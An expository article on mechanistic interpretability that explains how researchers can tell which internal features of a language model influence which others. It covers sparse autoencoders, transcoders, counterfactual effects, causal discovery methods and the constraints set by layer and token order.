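# Determining the direction of influence between internal features of a language model

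## Features, layers and what it means for one feature to influence another

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation between the text and those probabilities. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that tracks some property of the text, such as a mention of Texas or the sound of a rhyme. Researchers can extract thousands of features from a model as it processes a sentence. They can now routinely see which features are active together, but working out which ones produce which others is harder and requires different evidence.

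In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". Features for Dallas and features for Texas were both active, which could have happened in several ways. The Dallas features may have produced the Texas features, which then helped to produce "Austin". The model may instead have memorised a similar sentence and gone straight from Dallas to Austin, with the Texas features active but not contributing to the answer. Or the two groups of features may have come separately from the words of the prompt. A list of active features cannot distinguish between these possibilities. After experiments on the model, Lindsey and colleagues concluded that a two-step route through Texas exists alongside a shortcut.

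### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Claude, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters. Each token position gets a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors one layer after another. The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions to it:

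$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Leaving aside normalisation, which rescales the vector along the way, the residual stream at any layer is the original token vector plus everything that the blocks below have written. Something written at layer 3 is still available at layer 20 unless a block in between has cancelled it, so a feature can act directly on another one many layers above.

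$\mathrm{Attn}$ stands for attention, the part of the model that moves information between token positions. Each layer has several attention heads. For every position, a head computes weights over the positions available to it, known as its attention pattern. It then uses these weights to mix the contents of those positions, passed through fixed matrices, and adds the result to the residual stream. An earlier feature can therefore affect a later one through a head either by being part of the content that the head copies or by changing the weights. The model predicts the word after "is" from the residual stream at the position of "is", the last one, and whatever it has computed at the position of "Dallas" can get there only through attention.

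An $\mathrm{MLP}$ (multi-layer perceptron) is a block that works on each position separately. In its classic form it computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h+b_1)+b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ projects the residual stream $h$ onto many hidden units, called neurons, and $W_2$ writes the result back. Between them, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Because of $\sigma$, the same change to a neuron's input can have a large effect on one prompt and none on another. With the function above, for example, a small change has no effect if the neuron's input is well below zero.

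### Neurons, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Neurons are the simplest candidates for features. Much of the field gave up on them because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they are active on several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

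A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that attempts to undo the mixing. It approximates the activation vector $h$ at one place in the model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary $D$, written $h \approx Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of $z$, in the standard version $\|h-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. A person or a program then names each feature by finding what the passages that activate it most have in common, for example that they all concern Texas.

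An SAE describes the activity at one point in the model, but not how the next MLP transforms it. A transcoder models that transformation with sparse features that predict the MLP's output from its input. Each feature has one vector that determines what it responds to and another that determines what it writes. A researcher can therefore use the output vector of an earlier feature and the input vector of a later one to calculate how strongly the first feeds the second. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) chose transcoders over SAEs for this reason in *Circuit Tracing*, using a cross-layer version whose features can also write to later layers. However, a transcoder is a replacement for the MLP and may compute the output differently.

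Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat the features in an SAE's dictionary as one approximate decomposition among several that may be equally valid. A claim that feature A influences feature B is therefore about A and B as a particular dictionary defines them.

In late 2026 several researchers returned to studying neurons, which have the advantage of being parts of the model itself. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable. Its companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse and predictable units of computation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output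 as well as what activates it. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its output is consistent even though the inputs that activate it seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

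*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply that came within weeks, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs on each token to keep its predictions almost the same. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. The number probably matters more than the share for tracing influence, because each additional neuron is another possible source or target of influence.

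### Influence as a counterfactual

Barez and colleagues define a feature as something whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. That is a reasonable requirement for a finished explanation, but it assumes part of what a test of direction is meant to determine. For such a test, it is safer to use a weaker definition, in which a feature tracks a property of the text and may or may not affect what follows.

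*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the claims of interpretability research using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three questions: whether A correlates with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether, on a particular input, changing A would have changed B. Evidence that is enough to answer one question is not enough to answer the next. The Dallas puzzle concerns a single prompt, so it falls under the third question. Influence can then be defined as follows: A influences B on a given input if changing A, with the input held fixed, changes B.

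Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, writes $Y_x(u)$ for the value that $Y$ would take in situation $u$ if an outside intervention set $X$ to $x$. In a language model, the situation is the prompt, and $X$ and $Y$ are the activations of two features. Medical researchers can rarely measure such a quantity for one person, because they can't both treat and not treat the same patient at once. With a language model, a researcher can run the same prompt twice, once with the model untouched and once with $X$ altered, and compare the values of $Y$.

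Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic, and hold that counterfactual claims mostly cannot be verified without controlled supervision. Their worry is reasonable for claims about what a feature means, or about which of many possible edits would have produced some outcome. But we can measure the effect of one specified edit on one specified prompt by running the model again with that edit.

That measurement gives the total effect, the change by all routes together. Often the researcher also wants the direct effect, the part that passes through no other component under study. Suppose that A may act on C both directly and through B, and that A moves from a starting value $a^*$ to $a$. On a fixed prompt,

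$$\text{total} = C_{a} - C_{a^*}, \qquad \text{direct} = C_{a,\,B_{a^*}} - C_{a^*}, \qquad \text{indirect} = C_{a^*,\,B_{a}} - C_{a^*}$$

To measure the direct effect, we change A while holding B at its original value. To measure the indirect effect, we hold A at its original value and set B to the value it would have had if A had changed. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which components we list. If we add to the list a feature that lies on the path, some of the direct effect becomes indirect, even though the model has not changed.

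Direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. In an old example that Pearl retells, a contraceptive pill is suspected of causing thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. The pill's total effect on thrombosis could therefore be near zero even if its direct effect were harmful.

Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but not necessarily in a nonlinear one. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. If the patient is treated but aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, nothing happens, so the direct effect is zero. Aspirin without the treatment does nothing either, so the indirect effect is also zero. Yet the total effect is not zero, because a treated patient takes aspirin and is cured. A feature that becomes active only when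 two inputs arrive together behaves the same way, and the nonlinearity in an MLP makes such features possible.

### Three features with known answers

In an invented example, three features, A, B and C, loosely represent "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin", where "say Austin" promotes "Austin" as the next word. Across many prompts, A has variance 1. B equals $0.8A$ plus independent variation of variance 0.36, which represents everything else in a prompt that might activate "Texas", such as a mention of Houston. B therefore also has variance $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. C equals $0.5A + 0.5B$.

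If A goes from 0 to 1 on a prompt with none of the extra variation, B rises to 0.8 and C rises to $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$, which is A's total effect on C. With B held at 0, the same change raises C only to 0.5, which is A's direct effect. If A stays at 0 and B is set to 0.8, C rises to 0.4, which is the part of A's effect that passes through B.

| Feature raised by 1 | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
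|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 (0.5 direct, 0.4 through B) |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 (all direct) |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this example, raising A changes B, but raising B has no effect on A, so the influence runs from A to B. Real features are harder to analyze because they have thresholds and there are thousands of them, but the example is useful because the right answer is known for every pair.

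### One feature or a whole concept

So far, "Texas" has referred to both a feature and the concept it represents. A feature belongs to one layer and one token position, but a concept may have features at many layers and several positions. Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand into what they call supernodes, and their "Texas" is one of these groups. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

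"A drives B" means something different for features than for concepts. Imagine a "Dallas" feature at layer 4 that raises a "Texas" feature at layer 8, which in turn raises a second "Dallas" feature at layer 12. Each of these influences between features is definite and testable. For the concepts, "Dallas drives Texas" and "Texas drives Dallas" are both partly true, and the question of which drives which has no answer until someone specifies the layers and positions. The distinction also matters for negative results. If zeroing one "Texas" feature leaves the output unchanged, the concept may still matter a good deal, because other "Texas" features may have carried the information.

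### Four wrong answers

A method can get the direction of an arrow wrong, so that "Texas" seems to produce "Dallas" when "Dallas" produces "Texas". In the numerical example, this error would be an arrow from B to A, where the true effect is zero.

As Joshi and colleagues point out, a correlation between two features could result from a third factor that affects both just as well as from an effect of one on the other. In their example, the activations at some layer accurately predict that a model will refuse, but an earlier layer may encode a different concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. For "Dallas" and "Texas", the obvious candidate for a common cause is the wording of the prompt. Among the invented features, A affects both B and C, so B and C would rise and fall together even if B had no effect on C.

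Mistaking a mediated link for a direct one is a subtler error, because the direction of influence is still correct. Someone who reports A's whole effect of 0.9 on C as direct has missed B's role. In the Dallas case, the error would confuse a memorised shortcut with an inference by way of Texas. Replacing "Texas" with "California" halfway through the computation should have different effects in the two cases.

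Finally, a method can pick out a bystander, a feature that is reliably active when something happens but contributes little or nothing to it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Google's model Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked SAE features with an importance score that uses only observed activations and outputs. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero, a much smaller edit, raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of "Turkish". They chose this example after the main analyses, as an illustration, so it shows that a top-ranked feature can be close to a bystander but not how often this happens.

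## Why activation statistics leave the direction open

The easiest evidence to collect about two features is how strongly each one activates when the model runs on a lot of text. In this data, the invented features A ("Dallas") and B ("Texas") would each have variance 1, and their correlation would be 0.8.

Now suppose that the influence runs the other way, so that A equals 0.8B plus independent variation of variance 0.36. A's variance is then 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and the correlation is still 0.8. The same numbers can also arise with no influence between the two features at all. Let a hidden variable $H$ of variance 1, such as the topic of the prompt, feed both:

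$$A = \sqrt{0.8}\,H + e_A, \qquad B = \sqrt{0.8}\,H + e_B$$

If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are independent and each has variance 0.2, both features again have variance 1, and their covariance is $\sqrt{0.8}\times\sqrt{0.8}=0.8$. When all the variation is Gaussian (follows a bell curve), the averages, variances and covariances determine everything else about the data. No amount of text could then show which of the three accounts is correct, although they imply different results when a researcher changes a feature.

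| Account | Correlation | Change in B if A rises by 1 | Change in A if B rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drives B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B drives A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| H drives both | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,884 training sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They used a hidden common cause to control how often chosen values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. Then they trained SAEs and other feature extractors on the activations of two small open models reading these sentences. Above a correlation of 0.5, most methods became worse at recovering the separate concepts, even the ones that had access to the correct labels. So a hidden common cause can make the features themselves less distinct, before anyone tries to link them.

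### What conditional independence adds

Measuring a third feature provides more information but can still leave the direction open. Suppose "Dallas" affects "say Austin" only through "Texas", forming the chain A → B → C. Among prompts on which "Texas" is equally active, the activation of "Dallas" then gives no further information about "say Austin". In statistical terms, A and C are independent given B. The same is true in the reversed chain, C → B → A, and in the fork A ← B → C, where "Texas" drives both of the other features.

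In a collider, two features both feed a third. Suppose a "capital" feature and a "Texas" feature are unrelated across prompts and both feed "say Austin". If "say Austin" is strongly active and "capital" is weak, "Texas" is probably strong. The two inputs are independent until we fix the value of "say Austin", which makes them dependent. Chains and forks show the opposite pattern, in which the two outer features are dependent until we fix the value of the middle one.

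*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gives a criterion for when two causal accounts are indistinguishable in this way. Each account is represented as a graph of arrows with no loops. Two such graphs are Markov equivalent (they imply the same independences) if and only if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a collider whose two sources have no arrow between them.

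The philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed algorithms that search for such graphs in data. Roughly, the search starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes a link whenever the pair is independent given some set of other variables, and then looks for v-structures. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) explains that a link gets an arrow only if it points the same way in every equivalent graph.

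For the three invented features, this procedure would give no arrows. A affects B and C, and B affects C, so every pair is joined. A and B both affect C, but they are also linked to each other, so there is no v-structure. None of the six possible orderings of the features implies any independences, so the procedure cannot distinguish between them.

### Dependence graphs over SAE features

A 2026 research project looked for conditional dependence between features from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Two features are conditionally dependent if they stay related after accounting for all the others.

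For Gaussian variables, the textbook method is to invert the covariance matrix. A zero in the inverse, known as the precision matrix, means that two variables are independent given all the rest. That inverse is hard to estimate for a dictionary of 131,000 features. The project instead used nodewise LASSO, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed in 2006 and which *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* (2026) describes as a separate regression of each variable on the others. In one common form, the regression for feature $i$ is

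$$\hat\beta_i=\arg\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{n}\Big\|y_i-\sum_{j\neq i}\beta_{ij}\,y_j\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}|\beta_{ij}|$$

where $y_i$ holds $n$ recorded activations of the feature. The penalty $\lambda$ sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients are the neighbours of $i$.

An early run used layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, with about 131,000 features, and had five steps:

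1. Sample activations on random passages of web text, with 200 activation samples per feature.
2. Compute the correlations between features, apply a statistical test that limits the share of false positives, and keep only the strongest candidate neighbours of each feature.
3. Run the LASSO regression for each feature on its candidates, and keep an edge only if each of the two features selects the other.
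4. Repeat the process on 30 random samples.
5. For each sample, run the same analysis on a control copy that shuffles every feature's activations separately. Shuffling destroys any real relation, so edges in the control copy are due to chance.

| Samples in which the edge appears, at least | Edges found | Edges expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
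| 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| 30 | 302 | 0 |

Nearly all the edges that appear at least once could be noise, but only about 3.5% of those that appear at least twice are expected to be false. The 302 edges that appeared in every sample joined 227 features. A few small groups had clear grammatical themes, such as possessive pronouns or forms of "to be", while many of the smallest groups were mostly copies of the same feature.

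A later version, *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, adds a second dataset, WMDP-bio, which concerns hazardous biology. Some of the structure appeared in both datasets and some in only one. Neither raw correlations nor similarity between the features' output directions explained the graphs well, so the regressions seem to capture something beyond these. But the model's weights are the same for every input, so an edge that appears only on biology text must depend partly on the text, though the text may also be activating a mechanism that is inactive on other text.

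The method can't give these edges a direction, because step 3 keeps only mutual selections and so makes every edge symmetric. Dropping that rule wouldn't help much, since a regression can predict "Texas" from "Dallas" or "Dallas" from "Texas" regardless of which influences the other. The shuffled control can't settle the direction either, because a real relation outperforms it under all three accounts in the first table. A more basic problem is that an SAE computes all its feature activations at a given position from the same activation vector, so none of them is an input to another. If we set one to zero, the others at that layer and position keep their values.

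Such an edge need not represent a direct link in either direction. *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (2026) explains that when there are no hidden common causes, the precision matrix gives the true causal graph without its arrows, plus an extra edge between any two variables that directly influence the same third variable, called a collider. The extra edges appear because the regression holds the collider fixed.

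Conditioning can also hide a real link, as happens with the invented features. So far C has been an exact sum of A and B. Give it independent variation of variance 0.1, which brings its variance to 1. The correlations are then 0.8 between A and B and 0.9 for each of the other pairs. The correlation between A and B that remains after accounting for C is

$$\frac{0.8-0.9\times0.9}{\sqrt{(1-0.9^2)(1-0.9^2)}}=\frac{-0.01}{0.19}\approx-0.05$$

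The corresponding figure for each of the other two pairs is about 0.69. A nodewise LASSO would probably connect "say Austin" to both "Dallas" and "Texas" but leave out the link between those two, even though raising A by 1 raises B by 0.8. Someone who read the result as a chain would conclude that the two place features are related only through the answer.

### Patterns that come from the dictionary

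Some of the dependence between SAE features comes from how the SAE divides up the activations. One cause is splitting, in which one concept is spread over several features. Mueller and colleagues found that probes needed at least ten features per concept before adding more stopped helping much. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that some splitting is unavoidable. An SAE gives each feature a single output direction, so it needs several features to cover a concept that occupies two or more dimensions. Those features will be related in the data, but because they represent the same concept, an arrow between them would not show one concept influencing another.

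Near-copies of features cause the same problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) measured the overlap between two features in vision models as the share of times both are active out of the times at least one is. In one SAE, around 1,700 features had an overlap above half with their most similar sibling. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) linked features in adjacent layers by correlation and found many duplicates, so a strong correlation between layers may mean only that the residual stream has carried the same feature direction forward.

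Other features are active together because the model represents a meaning between them. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that a mixture of a feature for "some of" and one for "all of" tracks a range of phrases from "many of" to "almost all of". They concluded that researchers can't assume SAE features are independent, especially in small SAEs. Groups of coactive features can still be good candidates for an experiment. Researchers have used a handful of prompts to find such groups, including a group for a particular country, and changed a model's answers in predictable ways by ablating the whole group. These experiments show that the group affects the answer, but not which features in the group influence which others.

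Absorption is more misleading because it can reverse the sign of a relation. Suppose that whenever the text mentions Dallas, the model writes two orthogonal unit vectors, a "Texas" direction $d_T$ and a "Dallas" direction $d_D$. An SAE can reproduce $d_T+d_D$ with two features, each with activation 1, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. It can reproduce the sum equally well with a single feature along $(d_T+d_D)/\sqrt2$, with activation $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$, so training favours the single feature. This "Dallas" feature has absorbed the "Texas" direction, and the separate "Texas" feature stays at zero on mentions of Dallas but still activates on mentions of Houston.

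Whenever "Dallas" is active in the model, "Texas" is too. But in the SAE's features the two are never active together, so a researcher might conclude that "Dallas" suppresses "Texas". *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that this depends on dictionary size. It predicts that small SAEs learn one feature for the whole family, medium ones learn a combined feature for each specific case and lose the general one, and large ones recover the general and specific features separately. If that is right, two researchers could find opposite associations between the same two concepts in the same model by using dictionaries of different sizes.

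The way an SAE is trained also affects how common absorption is. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) notes that nested dictionaries, which contain smaller dictionaries within larger ones, reduce it. For layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports absorption scores of 51% for a standard SAE, 13% for a nested one and 9% for the paper's own design.

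Shen and colleagues also draw a graph with arrows between SAE features of the same layer, but their arrows run from broad features to specific ones. A child feature can have one or more parents, which must usually be active when the child is and must together match much of what the child writes. The child must also add something of its own to the reconstruction. For example, a feature for references to appellants has three parents, which respond to appellate expressions, words such as "appeal", and parties in litigation. All three were active at 442 of the child's 484 active positions.

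Arrows of this kind can point against the direction of influence. "Texas" is the broader concept, so if it were active whenever "Dallas" was, the graph would show "Texas" → "Dallas", although the influence in the invented example runs from "Dallas" to "Texas". Joint activity also isn't enough to show that one feature is a more general version of another. In *Tree SAE* (2026), Cao and colleagues show a child feature whose supposed parent is always active alongside it, but only at a spurious low level, and the two represent unrelated concepts. Shen and colleagues did run interventions, and found that adding or ablating their leading features changed the model's output more than the same edits to standard SAE features. Those experiments test how well a feature controls the output, not whether a parent feature influences its child.

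### Using the shape of the noise

The three accounts of A and B were indistinguishable because all the variation was Gaussian. When variation is not Gaussian, the shape of the data can reveal the direction of influence. LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model that Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, uses this idea.

Let A be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let B be 0.8A plus an independent term that is 0.6 or −0.6. The variances and the correlation are the same as before. We can predict each feature from the other and examine the prediction errors.

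| A | B | Left over from predicting B: B − 0.8A | Left over from predicting A: A − 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.84 |
| −1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.84 |
| −1 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.12 |

In the correct direction, the remainder is 0.6 or −0.6 equally often, whatever the value of A. In the wrong direction, the remainder is small when B is far from zero and large when B is near zero, so it depends on B even though its correlation with B is exactly zero. LiNGAM algorithms search for the ordering that leaves independent remainders. If the variation were Gaussian, zero correlation would imply independence, so both directions would leave independent remainders.

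SAE activations are not Gaussian, since only about 134 of the 131,000 features were active on an average token in the Gemma 2 27B run. But LiNGAM also requires linear relations and no hidden common causes, and it's hard to see how features of a language model could meet either condition. A feature whose activation can't go below zero isn't a linear function of its inputs, so the remainder may depend on the predictor even in the correct direction. A hidden common cause can make the remainders dependent in both directions, and an algorithm that has to choose will then pick the direction in which the dependence looks weaker.

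### Using time order

Current language models read from left to right, so a later token can't affect an earlier one. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, combine this fact with non-Gaussian noise. They model the activation vector $x_t$ at token $t$ of one layer as a mixture of hidden features $z_t$:

$$x_t = G z_t, \qquad z_t=\sum_{\tau} L_\tau z_{t-\tau}+M z_t+\varepsilon_t$$

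Each entry of $L_\tau$ is the effect of one feature on another feature $\tau$ tokens later, and each entry of $M$ is an effect within the same token. The noise $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of token $t$'s features that these effects don't explain. Training is similar to that of an SAE, but adds penalties that favour independent noise and few relations between features.

The guarantee behind the arrows assumes that the relations are linear, $M$ has no loops, and the noise is independent across features and tokens, with at most one Gaussian component. It also assumes that $G$ has full column rank, which rules out more features than activation dimensions. Even then, Song and colleagues prove only that one can recover the features up to an arbitrary invertible mixing. To recover individual features, they also assume that each feature with same-token effects has at least one target that no other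 feature affects. An earlier version of the paper had a stronger theorem, but the final version shows that the theorem's proof fails for a linear model with any same-token relations.

The guarantee doesn't cover most of the published examples. They use 3,072 features from Pythia-160m, a small open model whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns can't have full column rank, which the guarantee requires.

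The method works on data that fit its assumptions. It recovered both kinds of relation in an artificial system with three hidden features, and in systems with up to 1,024 dimensions the recovered features still had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. Song and colleagues then tested it on text with known patterns, such as US appeal decisions, where "APPEALS" tends to come near the start and "AFFIRMED" near the end. To measure how clearly the method picked out the expected pair of features, they divided the coefficient for that pair by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The result was 19.95 for legal text, 8.63 for XML files and 2.66 for emails. A regression on ordinary SAE features scored below 1 on all three.

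The main analysis used 50 million training tokens and allowed delays of up to 20 tokens. Features for nationalities, such as "Japanese", had an arrow with a coefficient of 0.81 to features for the nouns that follow them, such as "brands". Within a single token, a feature for months had an arrow to one for full dates, with a coefficient of only 0.02. Only the model's fit and the plausibility of the labels support these arrows, because the analysis did not include an intervention on the features. The labels are also unstable. Feature 2592 is labeled as a court's location in one example, and as "research", "magazine" or "module" in others.

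The direction of the same-token arrows is especially doubtful. To rule out loops, Song and colleagues force $M$ to be strictly lower triangular, which under their definition of $M$ lets a feature influence only higher-numbered features. Training could in principle number the features so that causes come before their effects, but the Pythia results don't show that it did. In all eight same-token relations in the paper's tables of Pythia results, the arrow runs from a higher-numbered feature to a lower-numbered one, so the tables and the equation seem to use different conventions. A reader can't tell from the examples alone which way these arrows should point.

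Even if every arrow described the data correctly, it wouldn't follow that one feature computes another inside Pythia. Both ends of a same-token arrow come from the same activation vector, as with the Gemma graphs. The time-delayed arrows join features at different tokens in the same layer's output, but attention reads from the output of the layer below. So while the model reads a fixed text, a "Japanese" feature in the output of layer 6 can't affect a "brands" feature in the same layer's output two words later. At most, the arrow reflects an influence from earlier layers, where the model may have related features.

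A statistical relationship between two features could also come entirely from the text. Before the first layer, the vector at each position carries no information about the other words, because attention has not yet moved information between positions. Yet a feature for "APPEALS" in those vectors would still help predict a feature for "AFFIRMED" some tokens later, because the words tend to appear in that order in court decisions.

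## What the order of layers and tokens settles

A transformer computes its layers in a fixed order, which provides information about direction that correlations don't. Within one forward pass (a single run of the model over a text), a feature can influence only features that the model computes later, at the same token position or a later one. Ameisen and colleagues build this rule into their attribution graphs, which map the influences between features on one prompt. In these graphs, a feature receives input only from earlier layers, at its own position or earlier ones.

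Order also matters inside a layer. Attention usually runs first and the MLP reads the result, so a feature in a layer's attention output can influence one in the same layer's MLP output. In some models, including Pythia, the two blocks run in parallel, so neither can influence the other within the layer. A feature can influence another at a later token only if there is an attention block between them. The table applies these rules to the Dallas prompt, where "is" follows "Dallas". "After layer 4" means in the residual stream once layer 4 has finished.

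| Feature A | Feature B | Possible influence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 4, at "Dallas" | After layer 8, at "Dallas" | A on B | Layers 5 to 8 read what A wrote |
| After layer 4, at "Dallas" | After layer 8, at "is" | A on B | Attention in layers 5 to 8 can carry it across |
| After layer 4, at "is" | After layer 8, at "Dallas" | None | Attention doesn't read later positions |
| After layer 4, at "Dallas" | After layer 4, at "is" | None | No attention block lies between them |
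| Attention output of layer 6, at "is" | MLP output of layer 6, at "is" | A on B | The MLP reads the attention output |
| Attention output of layer 6, at "Dallas" | MLP output of layer 6, at "is" | None | No attention block lies between them |
| After layer 6, at "is" | After layer 6, at "is" | None | Both come from the same activation vector |

No row allows influence in both directions. Once we know the layer and token position of two features, we know which way any influence between them must run, but we may still need to find out whether there is any. An 18-layer model reading ten tokens has 180 combinations of layer and position, which form 16,110 pairs. Influence is possible in only 8,415 of these pairs, or about 52%.

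### A permitted influence may not exist

Suppose the invented features A ("Dallas") and B ("Texas") are at the word "Dallas", after layers 4 and 8 respectively, and C ("say Austin") is at "is", after layer 12. Conditional independence could not distinguish between the six orderings, but only one fits the order of the layers. If there are no hidden common causes, we can regress each feature on the earlier ones and recover the true effects, which are 0.8 for A on B, 0.5 for A on C, and 0.5 for B on C.

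If a hidden variable drives both A and B, the regression of B on A still gives 0.8, even though A has no effect on B. Layer order rules out B driving A, but it can't establish whether A drives B or a hidden variable drives both.

An earlier feature may have no effect on a later one. The later feature may not respond to the direction that the earlier one writes, or the attention heads at "is" may give almost no weight to "Dallas". The prompt may also activate both features directly. In the text "Dallas, Texas", an early-layer "Dallas" feature at the first word comes before a later-layer "Texas" feature at the second, in both layer and position. The rule therefore allows the first feature to influence the second, but the word "Texas" could have activated the "Texas" feature by itself.

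### Concepts that feed each other

Layer order may not give a single direction of influence between two concepts, as in the imagined chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" and back to "Dallas". Ameisen and colleagues found a similar chain with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which "Denmark" completes. They traced it in two replacement models, in which sparse features replace the MLPs. In the model that used per-layer transcoders (PLTs), whose features write only to the output of their own layer, the graph contained a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in turn. Every arrow still runs from an earlier layer to a later one, but the two concepts influence each other.

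The other replacement model used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can each write to many later layers. Its graph collapsed the chain of Copenhagen features into features at layer 1, and the mutual reinforcement disappeared. The average path length from the prompt to the output was 2.3, compared with 3.7 in the per-layer graph. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model also contains the chain, and they leave open whether it does.

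Two such concepts can influence each other, and the size of each effect depends on the layers at which we start and stop, so a claim about their influence has to specify the direction and both layers. Suppose that each layer carries both activations forward, adds 0.3 times the "Copenhagen" activation to "Denmark", and adds 0.1 times the "Denmark" activation to "Copenhagen". Raising "Copenhagen" by 1 then raises "Denmark" by 0.3 one layer later and by about 0.91 three layers later. Raising "Denmark" by 1 raises "Copenhagen" by 0.1 one layer later and by about 0.30 three layers later.

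### The loop through generated text

Within one forward pass, a feature in the last layer can't affect the first layer. It can do so across forward passes when the model generates text, because each generated token becomes input to the next pass. On the Dallas prompt, a late "say Austin" feature helps produce the word "Austin", which then activates "Austin" features in the earliest layers at the next position. These may activate "Texas" features. A "Texas" feature can therefore help cause "say Austin" at one position and be partly a result of it at the next.

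An edit to a late feature can affect the early layers at the next position only if it changes the chosen token. With a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, that choice carries at most 17 bits of information. Running the model on a fixed text removes this route, because the text determines the next token.

### When a concept first becomes readable

Researchers often order concepts by the layer at which each first becomes readable. To find that layer, they train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a property of the text from each layer's activations. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, covers 56 probing studies that report where syntax is easiest to detect in the model.

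Suppose probes can detect "Dallas" from layer 4 but "Texas" only from layer 8. If "Texas" really is absent below layer 8, it can't have produced the "Dallas" features at layer 4. It could still influence "Dallas" features at layer 12, and these results aren't evidence that "Dallas" produced "Texas". "Texas" may also be present below layer 8, because a simple probe can miss a concept that the model encodes in a more complicated form.

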